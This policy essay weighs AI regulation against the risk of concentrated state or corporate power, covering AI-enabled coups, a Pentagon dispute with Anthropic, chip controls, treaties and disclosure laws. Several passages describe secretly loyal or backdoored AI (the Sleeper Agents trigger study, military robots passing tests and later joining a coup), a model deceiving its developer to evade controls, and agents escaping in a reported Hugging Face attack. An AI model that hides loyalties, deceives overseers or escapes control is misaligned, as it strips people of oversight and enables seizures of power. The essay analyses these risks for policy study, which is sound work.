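A government that must approve AI models can easily use that power to censor them. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were testing models' answers to political questions. In July 2025 President Trump told American agencies to buy only models free of what he considered ideological bias. The order covered only government purchases, and the First Amendment would make a wider rule hard to defend. But an agency that licensed every model could informally ask developers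 for the same thing.

### What usually ends a dictatorship

*The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) examines the worst case, a lasting totalitarian government that tries to control nearly every part of life. Most totalitarian governments of the twentieth century didn't last. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China changed course under later leaders who no longer fully believed in the system they had inherited.

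In a post for Econlib (2005), Caplan argued that a regime outlives its founder only if his successors stay loyal to its ideas, and that rulers find this loyalty hard to maintain. A country that shuts out the rest of the world falls dangerously behind its rivals, but if it stays open, its future leaders see that people live better elsewhere and lose faith in the regime's ideas. He therefore feared any technology that would solve the problem of succession, and any movement towards world government, which would leave no freer country to compete with.

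AGI could help a dictator by continuing to enforce his instructions after his death and by supplying the inventions that a closed country usually lacks.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand, a figure he repeated for Econlib (2008). In the chapter, he lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admitted that these were guesses. North Korea is an awkward case for him, because the same family has ruled it for three generations next to a far richer and freer South.

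Still, the guesses roughly indicate how much a world government would have to achieve. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, raising its chance from 5 to 25 per cent adds 20 points of risk, so the government would have to reduce other risks by more than 20 points. A reduction that large is conceivable for someone like Max Tegmark, who puts the chance of losing control of AGI at over 90 per cent, but impossible for anyone who puts the total danger at 10 per cent. Caplan's argument is much weaker against a treaty, because its members remain separate countries.

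### A ruler who needs nobody

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the same danger, lists resistance as a typical cause of a regime's fall, along with war and failed succession. People often resist by not doing what they are told. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly, and some commanders later testified that they hadn't carried out orders to drag legislators out. Within three hours of the declaration, the parliament voted to end martial law.

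Even a dictator now needs soldiers to fight for him and officials to run the country, and they can refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each has a 70 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. If one AI system does all ten jobs and its owner has trained it to obey him, the coup no longer depends on commanders who might refuse.

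The simplest danger is an army or civil service whose AI systems openly take orders from one leader. Systems could also be secretly loyal to someone. Military robots, for example, could pass every security test and later take part in a coup. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) provides some evidence that this is technically possible. It describes a model trained to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Finally, a few people could get exclusive access to systems better than any human expert at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

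Davidson described three routes to power in Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025). Plotters could turn an existing army's AI against the government, or a private group could build its own armed force. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle checks and balances, which might be the hardest case to recognise in time.

All this assumes AI far more capable and more widely used in armies than it is today. Armies could keep people in the important posts to prevent coups, but they would be under pressure to automate if a rival gained an advantage by doing so.

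Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, buy critical systems from more than one supplier and supervise frontier developers more closely. So people who fear a coup have reason to support some regulation, including regulation of the state.

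Sharing powerful models widely also makes them easier to misuse. A licensing agency worried about hackers would probably restrict the best models to a few approved users, giving them the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 gives some idea of how a government uses the leverage it already has. The most detailed account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough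 for such warfare and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either ban.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the label implied that Claude was too risky to use, while the act would have treated it as essential.

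Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon has a good argument that the elected president, not a company, should decide how the armed forces fight. But it could have acted on that principle by choosing another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Cutting Anthropic off from unrelated customers looks more like punishment.

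Two courts have disagreed about whether the government's action against Anthropic was lawful. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and broken the relevant statute. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and it argued instead that it could not trust the company.

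Hegseth had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a different statute, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law covered a contractor that was honest about its restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

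For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

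The outcome matters for other developers too. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the court that companies may stop building in safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes. A rule that military AI must refuse to help with a coup is one such safeguard.

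### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department also ordered Anthropic to block all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted model on which Fable 5 was based. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everybody.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it considered the flaw minor, though it had an interest in saying so. The department lifted the order on 30 June. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that Anthropic had promised to address the security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said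 his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

This was licensing in practice, although Congress had never passed a licensing law. The department relied on export rules, which normally cover transfers of things such as source code, but a customer who types a question into Fable never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain".

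Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that this kind of letter didn't need such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if developers ignored the government's new voluntary testing scheme, which means the scheme is not entirely voluntary. OpenAI had already agreed, at the government's request, to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first, while warning that this "should not become the long-term default" (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026).

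Officials can fairly reply that if a model might help criminals break into hospitals or power grids, they can't wait months for a hearing. They also reversed the order within three weeks. But they published no evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was a sensible precaution or a way to pressure a company the administration was fighting in court.

The episode showed that American officials can already stop a model by private letter, so any proposed law should be compared with that existing power. Anthropic said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by statute. A licensing law with published criteria, deadlines and appeals might leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have now, if it replaced the private letters rather than adding to them.

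### Companies can misuse power too

If the state stays away from AGI, the companies that build it keep the power. In a summary for Forethought, Davidson and colleagues say that leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup.

Companies face fewer checks than democratic governments do. The public doesn't elect their leaders, and freedom-of-information laws don't cover private companies. The Pentagon had to hand over its memos and emails in court because the law requires an agency to justify its decisions. A customer who loses access to a model because a company changes its terms usually can't demand an explanation.

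Very few people can control a company. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds most of the votes at Meta. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees had more power than the board, but a company whose AGI did their work could ignore such a threat.

Companies have no police, prisons or armies, and customers can leave them for a competitor. These limits protect people today, but they would protect them much less if only one company had AGI. Someone who fears concentrated power therefore needs to ask how much power a particular rule would transfer, and to whom.

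### How much power each rule gives the state

The table ranks the main kinds of rule by how much new power they give officials, from least to most. The order is a judgement, and a rule's details can change its place.

| Rule | What officials gain | How they could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | Very little, since everyone sees the same documents | Fining only unfriendly companies for late reports |
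| Liability | Little, since judges and juries decide | Suing companies the government dislikes |
| Outside audits | Some, especially if officials choose the auditors | Collecting secrets for the armed forces |
| Licensing | The ability to stop any covered model | Trading approval for censorship or military access |
| Ban | The ability to find and close hidden projects | Exempting the state's own project |
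| State monopoly | AGI itself | Spying, fighting or staying in power |

Requiring companies to report in secret gives the state more power than requiring them to publish, because officials then know things that the public, the courts and other companies don't. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since a report that explains how a model breaks into computers would help criminals if published.

Licensing gives the state much more power, because an official who can refuse permission can ask for something in return for granting it. In September 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate burglary, Nixon told aides that the paper would have trouble renewing its television licences. Challengers, some with ties to Nixon, soon contested the licences of the paper's two Florida stations. The procedure protected the *Post*, which kept both licences after a long and expensive fight,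 but a company with less money might have dropped the story.

A ban gives officials less power than a state monopoly would only if it also covers the government's own research. Otherwise, it creates a state monopoly. In the break-even rule, k is close to zero for a duty to publish, so even a modest benefit can justify that duty. A state monopoly could add a risk of permanent tyranny, so it would have to remove a great deal of danger to be justified.

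### What can still hold the state back

Courts can check a lasting penalty better than a short one. Judge Lin first ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, about two and a half weeks after it sued, when she granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The Fable order lasted about as long as that wait, so a court working at the same speed would hardly have shortened it. A statute's wording also matters a great deal, since the two rulings on the Pentagon reached opposite results in the same dispute under different laws. A law that defines the danger narrowly and requires officials to give evidence before they act would leave a judge less room to defer to them.

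Within six days of the Fable order, a bipartisan group of House members demanded its legal basis, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls* (2026). At the July hearing, members of both parties asked whether the bureau should write rules openly instead. The bureau was seeking to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, which gave Congress leverage. But the order ended because Anthropic negotiated with the administration.

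Congress can also grant a power much more easily than it can take one back, because a president who wants to keep the power can veto its repeal. If the law has an expiry date, the power lapses unless both chambers vote to renew it, though Congress kept renewing the surveillance power in the PATRIOT Act. A law could also let one agency block a model for a few days and require a judge or a second agency to approve a longer block.

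Buying from several suppliers makes a government less vulnerable to one disloyal model, but it does less to protect the public from government abuse. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. When suppliers compete, the one that refuses an abusive request loses the contract. Congress could impose the same limits on every military AI system, so that no company has to insist on them alone.

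All of these checks rely on officials and soldiers obeying the law even when the president doesn't want them to. Judges can't enforce their rulings themselves, so a president whose machines obey only him could ignore those rulings. Congress would therefore need to pass limits on the government's own AI, and test that the systems follow them, before the armed forces come to depend on it.

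## Whether development will move beyond the rule's reach

Even if a government passes a sensible AI law and applies it competently, dangerous work may continue wherever the law doesn't apply. Economists who study pollution call this kind of problem leakage. When a country taxes carbon, some factories move abroad, and others lose customers to foreign factories that don't pay the tax.

Leakage can make a rule do more harm than good if the work moves to less careful developers. Suppose a law stops 100 units of dangerous AI work at home, and 40 units start up elsewhere. If the new developers are equally careful, the law reduces the total danger by 60 units. If the work is twice as dangerous in their hands, the reduction is only 20 units, and if it is three times as dangerous, the total danger rises by 20. The law increases the total danger whenever the share of work that moves, multiplied by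 how many times as dangerous it becomes, is greater than one.

A company can escape a law by moving its laboratory or renting computers in another country. Development often shifts abroad even when no company moves, because foreign competitors keep working and take the regulated companies' customers and staff. Work can also pass from large companies to developers whom officials don't watch, such as secret projects or hobbyists who download an open model and remove its safeguards.

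A law can discourage companies from moving abroad if it covers anyone who sells a model in the country, wherever they built it. The European Union's AI Act has this scope, but it doesn't reach a developer with no European customers, and it can't prevent an accident during training on another continent.

### Why a ban might fail

Ben Goertzel, who took part in the 2003 debate, later argued that governments were very unlikely to ban AGI and probably couldn't do it effectively. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) considered the question separately for the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik moment", named after the Soviet satellite that startled Americans in 1957. That moment would come when an achievement made it obvious to politicians and the public that useful, human-level AGI was within reach.

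They thought a ban would have no clear target before that moment. Search engines, trading systems and military planners already used AI, and a workshop of a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on a test to distinguish such programs from early AGI. They also thought that no government would give up products this useful, and that if one did slow down, others would speed up to take advantage.

After the breakthrough, AGI would look too valuable to give up. Some countries might ban it, but others would keep developing it faster than diplomats could negotiate. Foreign governments can detect a nuclear test from far away, but they might not be able to detect a secret AGI project. Goertzel and Pitt allowed one exception: if progress stalled after the breakthrough, governments might have time to agree on treaties.

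Goertzel and Pitt also warned that a failed ban could be far riskier than no ban. Cooperative countries would stop, leaving the work to "rogue nations", which might take longer but care less about ethics. Goertzel and Pitt had an interest in this conclusion, since they were building an open-source AGI themselves and the last of their nine recommendations was to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

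The Sputnik moment has probably happened. ChatGPT was a good candidate in 2022, and the American and Chinese presidents now discuss "superintelligence" at summits. Goertzel and Pitt were right that no country would ban AGI and that diplomacy would be slow. Their prediction that governments wouldn't interfere with profitable AI was less accurate. American officials took Fable 5 away from its users for 18 days, and China's safety review delayed a chatbot from the technology company Baidu by about six months, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025).

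Goertzel and Pitt's claim that monitoring would be next to impossible has held up worst. In 2012 it was reasonable to imagine a small team writing an AGI on ordinary computers. Frontier developers now need enormous data centres, and compute thresholds, though crude, separate most ordinary AI from the frontier. A government could also stop the next training run without taking away today's chatbots, so a halt wouldn't require what Goertzel and Pitt thought absurd, forcing people back from Google to a search engine of 1997.

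The warning about a failed ban still holds if uncooperative countries can build AGI without help, which depends on how much they rely on research and chips from the leaders in AI.

### If one country stops for a year

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese and most of the leading closed ones are American, so this is roughly how far China trails the United States. The gap may be larger, since American companies have models they haven't released.

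Suppose the United States halts all frontier training for a year while everyone else continues at the same pace. The followers reach the American level after four months and are eight months past it by the end of the year. Without the halt, the world's most advanced AI would have moved forward by twelve months, so the year-long halt delays it by only four.

The followers might not keep their old pace, though. If they progress at a fraction r of it, they catch up after 4/r months. The table gives positions in months of progress at the old pace.

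| Followers' speed | They catch up after | Their position after a year | Delay to the world's most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old speed | 2.7 months | 14 months ahead | −2 months |
| Unchanged | 4 months | 8 months ahead | 4 months |
| Half | 8 months | 2 months ahead | 10 months |
| One third | 12 months | Level | 12 months |
| One quarter | 16 months | 1 month behind | 12 months |

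The halt makes dangerous AI arrive sooner only if the followers speed up by more than a third, perhaps because investors and researchers leave America to join them.

They could also slow down, because followers learn a lot from the leader. They read its papers, hire its former staff and train their own models on its models' answers. Some also steal, and Abiri mentions a 2023 breach in which hackers got details of OpenAI's technology. During a halt, followers could still copy the leader's existing work, which would probably help them until they drew level and much less afterwards. If they ran at full speed for four months and at half speed for the other eight, they would finish four months ahead of the leader, and the halt would have delayed the most advanced AI by eight months.

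Restricting chips could slow the followers sooner. If they depend on chips that the halting country and its allies control, those countries can stop selling them new chips or renting them computing power. The followers would still have the chips they had already bought. To keep its lead through the year, the United States would have to cut their average speed to less than a third, which would be hard to do with export controls alone.

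### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the best case that governments could enforce limits across borders. Developers need algorithms, data and computing power to build AI, and the chips that supply computing power are much easier to control than algorithms. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to an important encryption algorithm.

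Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place and drawing a great deal of electricity, so officials can detect them. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023, typically using more than 100 megawatts each. Officials can also withhold chips, because whoever has a chip can stop other people from using it, and two people can't use the same computing power at once. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each chip model runs, so they can work out roughly what a data centre could train.

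A handful of governments could slow AI development almost everywhere, because a few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relies on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, knows how to build and that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. In the figures that Sastry and colleagues use, Nvidia, an American company, had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. A country that those governments cut off couldn't quickly replace these suppliers.

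With enough cooperation, those governments could keep an international register of chips, limit how many chips can work together, or require several parties to approve a large training run. Some of these ideas still need basic research. Hibbard made a similar proposal in 2003, to build a control into every powerful chip.

Chip controls are much less effective once a model exists. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model, and a thief can send a copy anywhere. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that governments have to control development as well as use. They also warn that some narrow but dangerous models don't need many chips.

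Controls also give people a reason to evade them or make their own chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 for about $6 million, while its American competitors spent roughly $100 million. It used weaker chips that American rules had restricted. Abiri treats this as a sign that clever engineering can overcome a hardware shortage, but adds that the full cost of developing the model was probably much higher.

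The United States is using chip restrictions to stay ahead of China rather than to enforce a safety agreement. On 16 November 2026 it tightened them again, including for foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China could still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, but was ordering few of them while it built its own industry. He thought that industry was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He had a reason to sound confident because he was defending his government's policy. China threatened to retaliate (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

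If Bessent is right, a few governments will be able to enforce limits by controlling chips for some years, though the American agency that enforces the present controls is badly understaffed. These governments will lose much of that ability once China can make enough good chips itself, and the controls give it a strong reason to try. A treaty that relies on chips would therefore be easier to enforce if governments agreed on it soon.

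### Giving up rules to stay ahead

Many politicians conclude from leakage that their country should avoid any rule that might slow it down. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". He thinks it makes sense only if three claims are true, and he rejects all of them: that a country can turn a burst of speed into a lasting lead, that safety rules slow development a lot, and that getting ahead makes the country safer than the rules would have.

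His strongest evidence is about leads. On a popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and in 2024 it attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment in AI. Some of the other gaps he cites had to shrink, because the leading models were already close to full marks on the tests. But the four-month lead that Epoch AI reports is also short.

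He is less convincing when he argues that good regulation speeds up innovation, since much of the research on this concerns environmental rules. He does show that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and that its companies closed much of the gap while following them. This weakens the claim that any regulation will let China win the race, though it doesn't prove that a much stricter American law would be harmless.

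Abiri mainly argues that if each country drops its safeguards to get ahead, they all end up with dangerous systems and hardly any lead. Rivals may also steal a poorly secured AGI from the country that builds it first. Some people reply that safety researchers need to study the most advanced models, so slowing development would slow their work too. Abiri answers with the example of genetic engineering. Biologists paused some of their experiments, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss the risks, and then resumed under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. This also partly answers Goertzel and Pitt, who struggled to find cases of countries slowing down a useful technology because of speculative risks, though genetic engineers had almost no products to sell in 1975.

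The disagreement depends on how much a lead of a few months matters. If AGI can quickly improve itself, the first country to build it might turn a four-month lead into a permanent one, and we could learn little from evidence about chatbots. Abiri accepts that racing could be rational if a short lead brought a decisive advantage. Someone who expects such an advantage will want to win the race, but also has more reason to fear a system that its makers don't control.

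Quick copying weakens purely national rules too. If foreign developers can match a dangerous model within months, a law that stops it at home protects people only for those months. Abiri's argument therefore supports rules shared between countries, or national rules that delay releases only briefly, better than a long halt in one country. If a safety test delays each release by two weeks while the company keeps working on its next model, the company stays two weeks behind instead of falling two weeks further behind with every model.

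### Two treaties

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons, and the other members promised not to build any and to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are only nine.

The treaty has also failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. Iraq was a member while it ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, and inspectors who visited its declared sites discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea joined in 1985, announced that it was leaving in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But governments learned from Iraq and gave inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared sites, and most members have since accepted those powers.

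The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons for everybody but has no inspectors. The Soviet programme that violated it employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments understood its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Negotiators later spent years on an inspection plan. The United States rejected it in 2001, saying it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose American drug companies' secrets.

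Training a frontier model resembles making nuclear fuel, because both require large, expensive sites and equipment from very few suppliers, which inspectors can count. A finished model is more like a germ, since it is cheap to copy and easy to hide. AI research also resembles biology in that the same work can serve good and bad purposes. An AI treaty could therefore base its rules for large data centres on the nuclear system, but it would need to stop dangerous models before anyone finished training them.

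The nuclear comparison is too hopeful in two ways. Iraq worked on a bomb for years without getting one, and the world survived when North Korea succeeded. But if one secret AGI project could cause a catastrophe, a treaty with the same record might not be good enough. An AGI agreement would also have to restrain the United States and China, while the nuclear treaty let the strongest countries keep their weapons. Superpowers have accepted such limits before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch, and that treaty lasted until 2019.

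### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Yudkowsky, who challenged Hibbard in 2003 to name one enforceable regulation, later proposed far stricter regulation than Hibbard had. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He wanted governments to track every advanced chip and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He and Nate Soares repeated the call for an international halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

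This is a smaller change of mind than it seems. In 2003 he objected that officials couldn't tell a safe design from an unsafe one, and a halt doesn't require them to. He had instead given up on his alternative, in which a small and careful project solved the safety problem before anyone else built AGI. By 2022 he wrote that he didn't expect anyone to solve it in time.

Enforcing the treaty with airstrikes would create a serious risk of war, especially if the target country had nuclear weapons. Airstrikes can also drive a programme into secrecy. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into its secret nuclear weapons programme.

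Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute have since drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, until development could proceed without catastrophic risks. People could keep using today's AI. Since the members wouldn't trust one another, the agreement relies heavily on verification.

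The draft's limits on training would solve much of the leakage problem, because the two countries that matter most would stop together. Its limits on research also have a good reason behind them. If researchers kept finding more efficient methods, a secret project would need fewer chips every year, until inspectors had little chance of finding it. The draft would also stop research that makes cheating harder to detect.

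Research is much harder to police than chips. Inspectors can count the machines in a data centre, but they can't see what a mathematician is thinking about. Sastry and colleagues note that civil liberties rightly limit what governments can do to control talented people. Data centres would also still be running existing models, so inspectors would have to tell ordinary use from forbidden training without reading everyone's messages. A treaty that limited only training would be easier to enforce, but better algorithms would gradually weaken it.

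Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have so far agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit it. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi went a little further in September 2026. They set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' published texts side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence" wherever the Chinese text uses "AI".

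Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

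That promise is hard to assess. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote that AI should stay under human control but didn't mention any military limits (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, in Czech). Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards, but when an interviewer asked what these would be, he said they hadn't gone into definitions (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, in Romanian). He also said at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

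The incident channel is more promising, because both countries would want to know quickly whether a cyberattack was deliberate or came from a runaway AI agent. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own large companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Without a federal reporting law, American officials might learn of an incident only if the company chose to tell them. Such a law would therefore help even people who think only an international agreement can make AGI safe.

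Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder to reach any agreement that would slow China down.

Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)). Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so they may spend more of their time there on chips and tariffs than on AI safety.

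## Kinds of regulation that need less from government

A legislator who distrusts the agency that would enforce an AI law can choose rules that require less of it. Officials can post a company's safety report online without understanding the company's model, and they can leave judgments about the model's design to a court or a private auditor. But someone still has to judge the model, and the people who do it in place of officials have faults too.

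### Disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves most decisions about how to manage catastrophic risks to the companies. A large frontier developer must write a plan for managing these risks, publish it and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise the risks it looked for and what it found. If it breaks its plan, the attorney general can seek a fine without proving that the plan was any good. Officials with little technical training can often enforce this requirement, because they are comparing what a company promised with what it did.

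The drawback is that a vague plan is hard to violate. A company can also change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The rule would not stop a company from dropping a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in within half an hour.

Disclosure has sometimes changed how companies behave. A 1986 law made American factories publish how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. The law set no limits on releases, but reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade, partly because factories changed how they measured them. Neighbours and journalists could rank factories by pounds of chemicals released, but nobody has a comparable unit for the danger of an AI model.

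Incident reporting helps officials who would otherwise learn about accidents from the news. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give a developer 72 hours. Illinois adopted a similar law in July 2026. The three laws have nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

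Those definitions are narrow. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures somebody. Other harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

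The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report, though a regulator might have replied that the agents' escape showed a catastrophic risk. Aviation handles near misses better. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of them from pilots and others, who can often avoid a penalty for an honest mistake by reporting it promptly. An AI law could create a similar system for escapes that happen to do little damage.

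Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the main financial regulator 7 per cent. Most of the employees the researchers could identify lost their jobs or had their duties changed. SB 53 forbids retaliation and requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for complaints. But it protects only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a danger while training a model may have to rely on more general laws.

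### Courts and insurers

Liability needs even less preparation from officials, because courts act only after harm occurs. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for the harm if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. Either rule gives the developer a reason to use its knowledge of its own models, which an agency lacks, to prevent harm.

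In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball argues that liability is suited to most uses of AI but is a poor way to govern its development. Roughly half of what American defendants pay in liability cases reaches the victims, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. Judges and juries without special expertise would write the first standards, in whatever order cases arrived. Victims would also tend to sue the richest company involved, even if the harm came from a product that a careless startup had built on that company's model. Ball thinks it makes no more sense to hold a developer responsible for every customer's misuse than to sue an electricity company for a crime committed with a computer. But he accepts that a developer should pay if its own model escapes during testing and defrauds people.

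The comparison with electricity is weaker for the most capable models, because an AI developer can monitor requests and refuse some of them, whereas a power company can't tell what a customer is planning.

Liability fails for a different reason if the harm exceeds what the company can pay. In the earlier example, a company worth $1 trillion could earn $10 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1 in 10,000 risk of a disaster that would cost far more than the company could cover.

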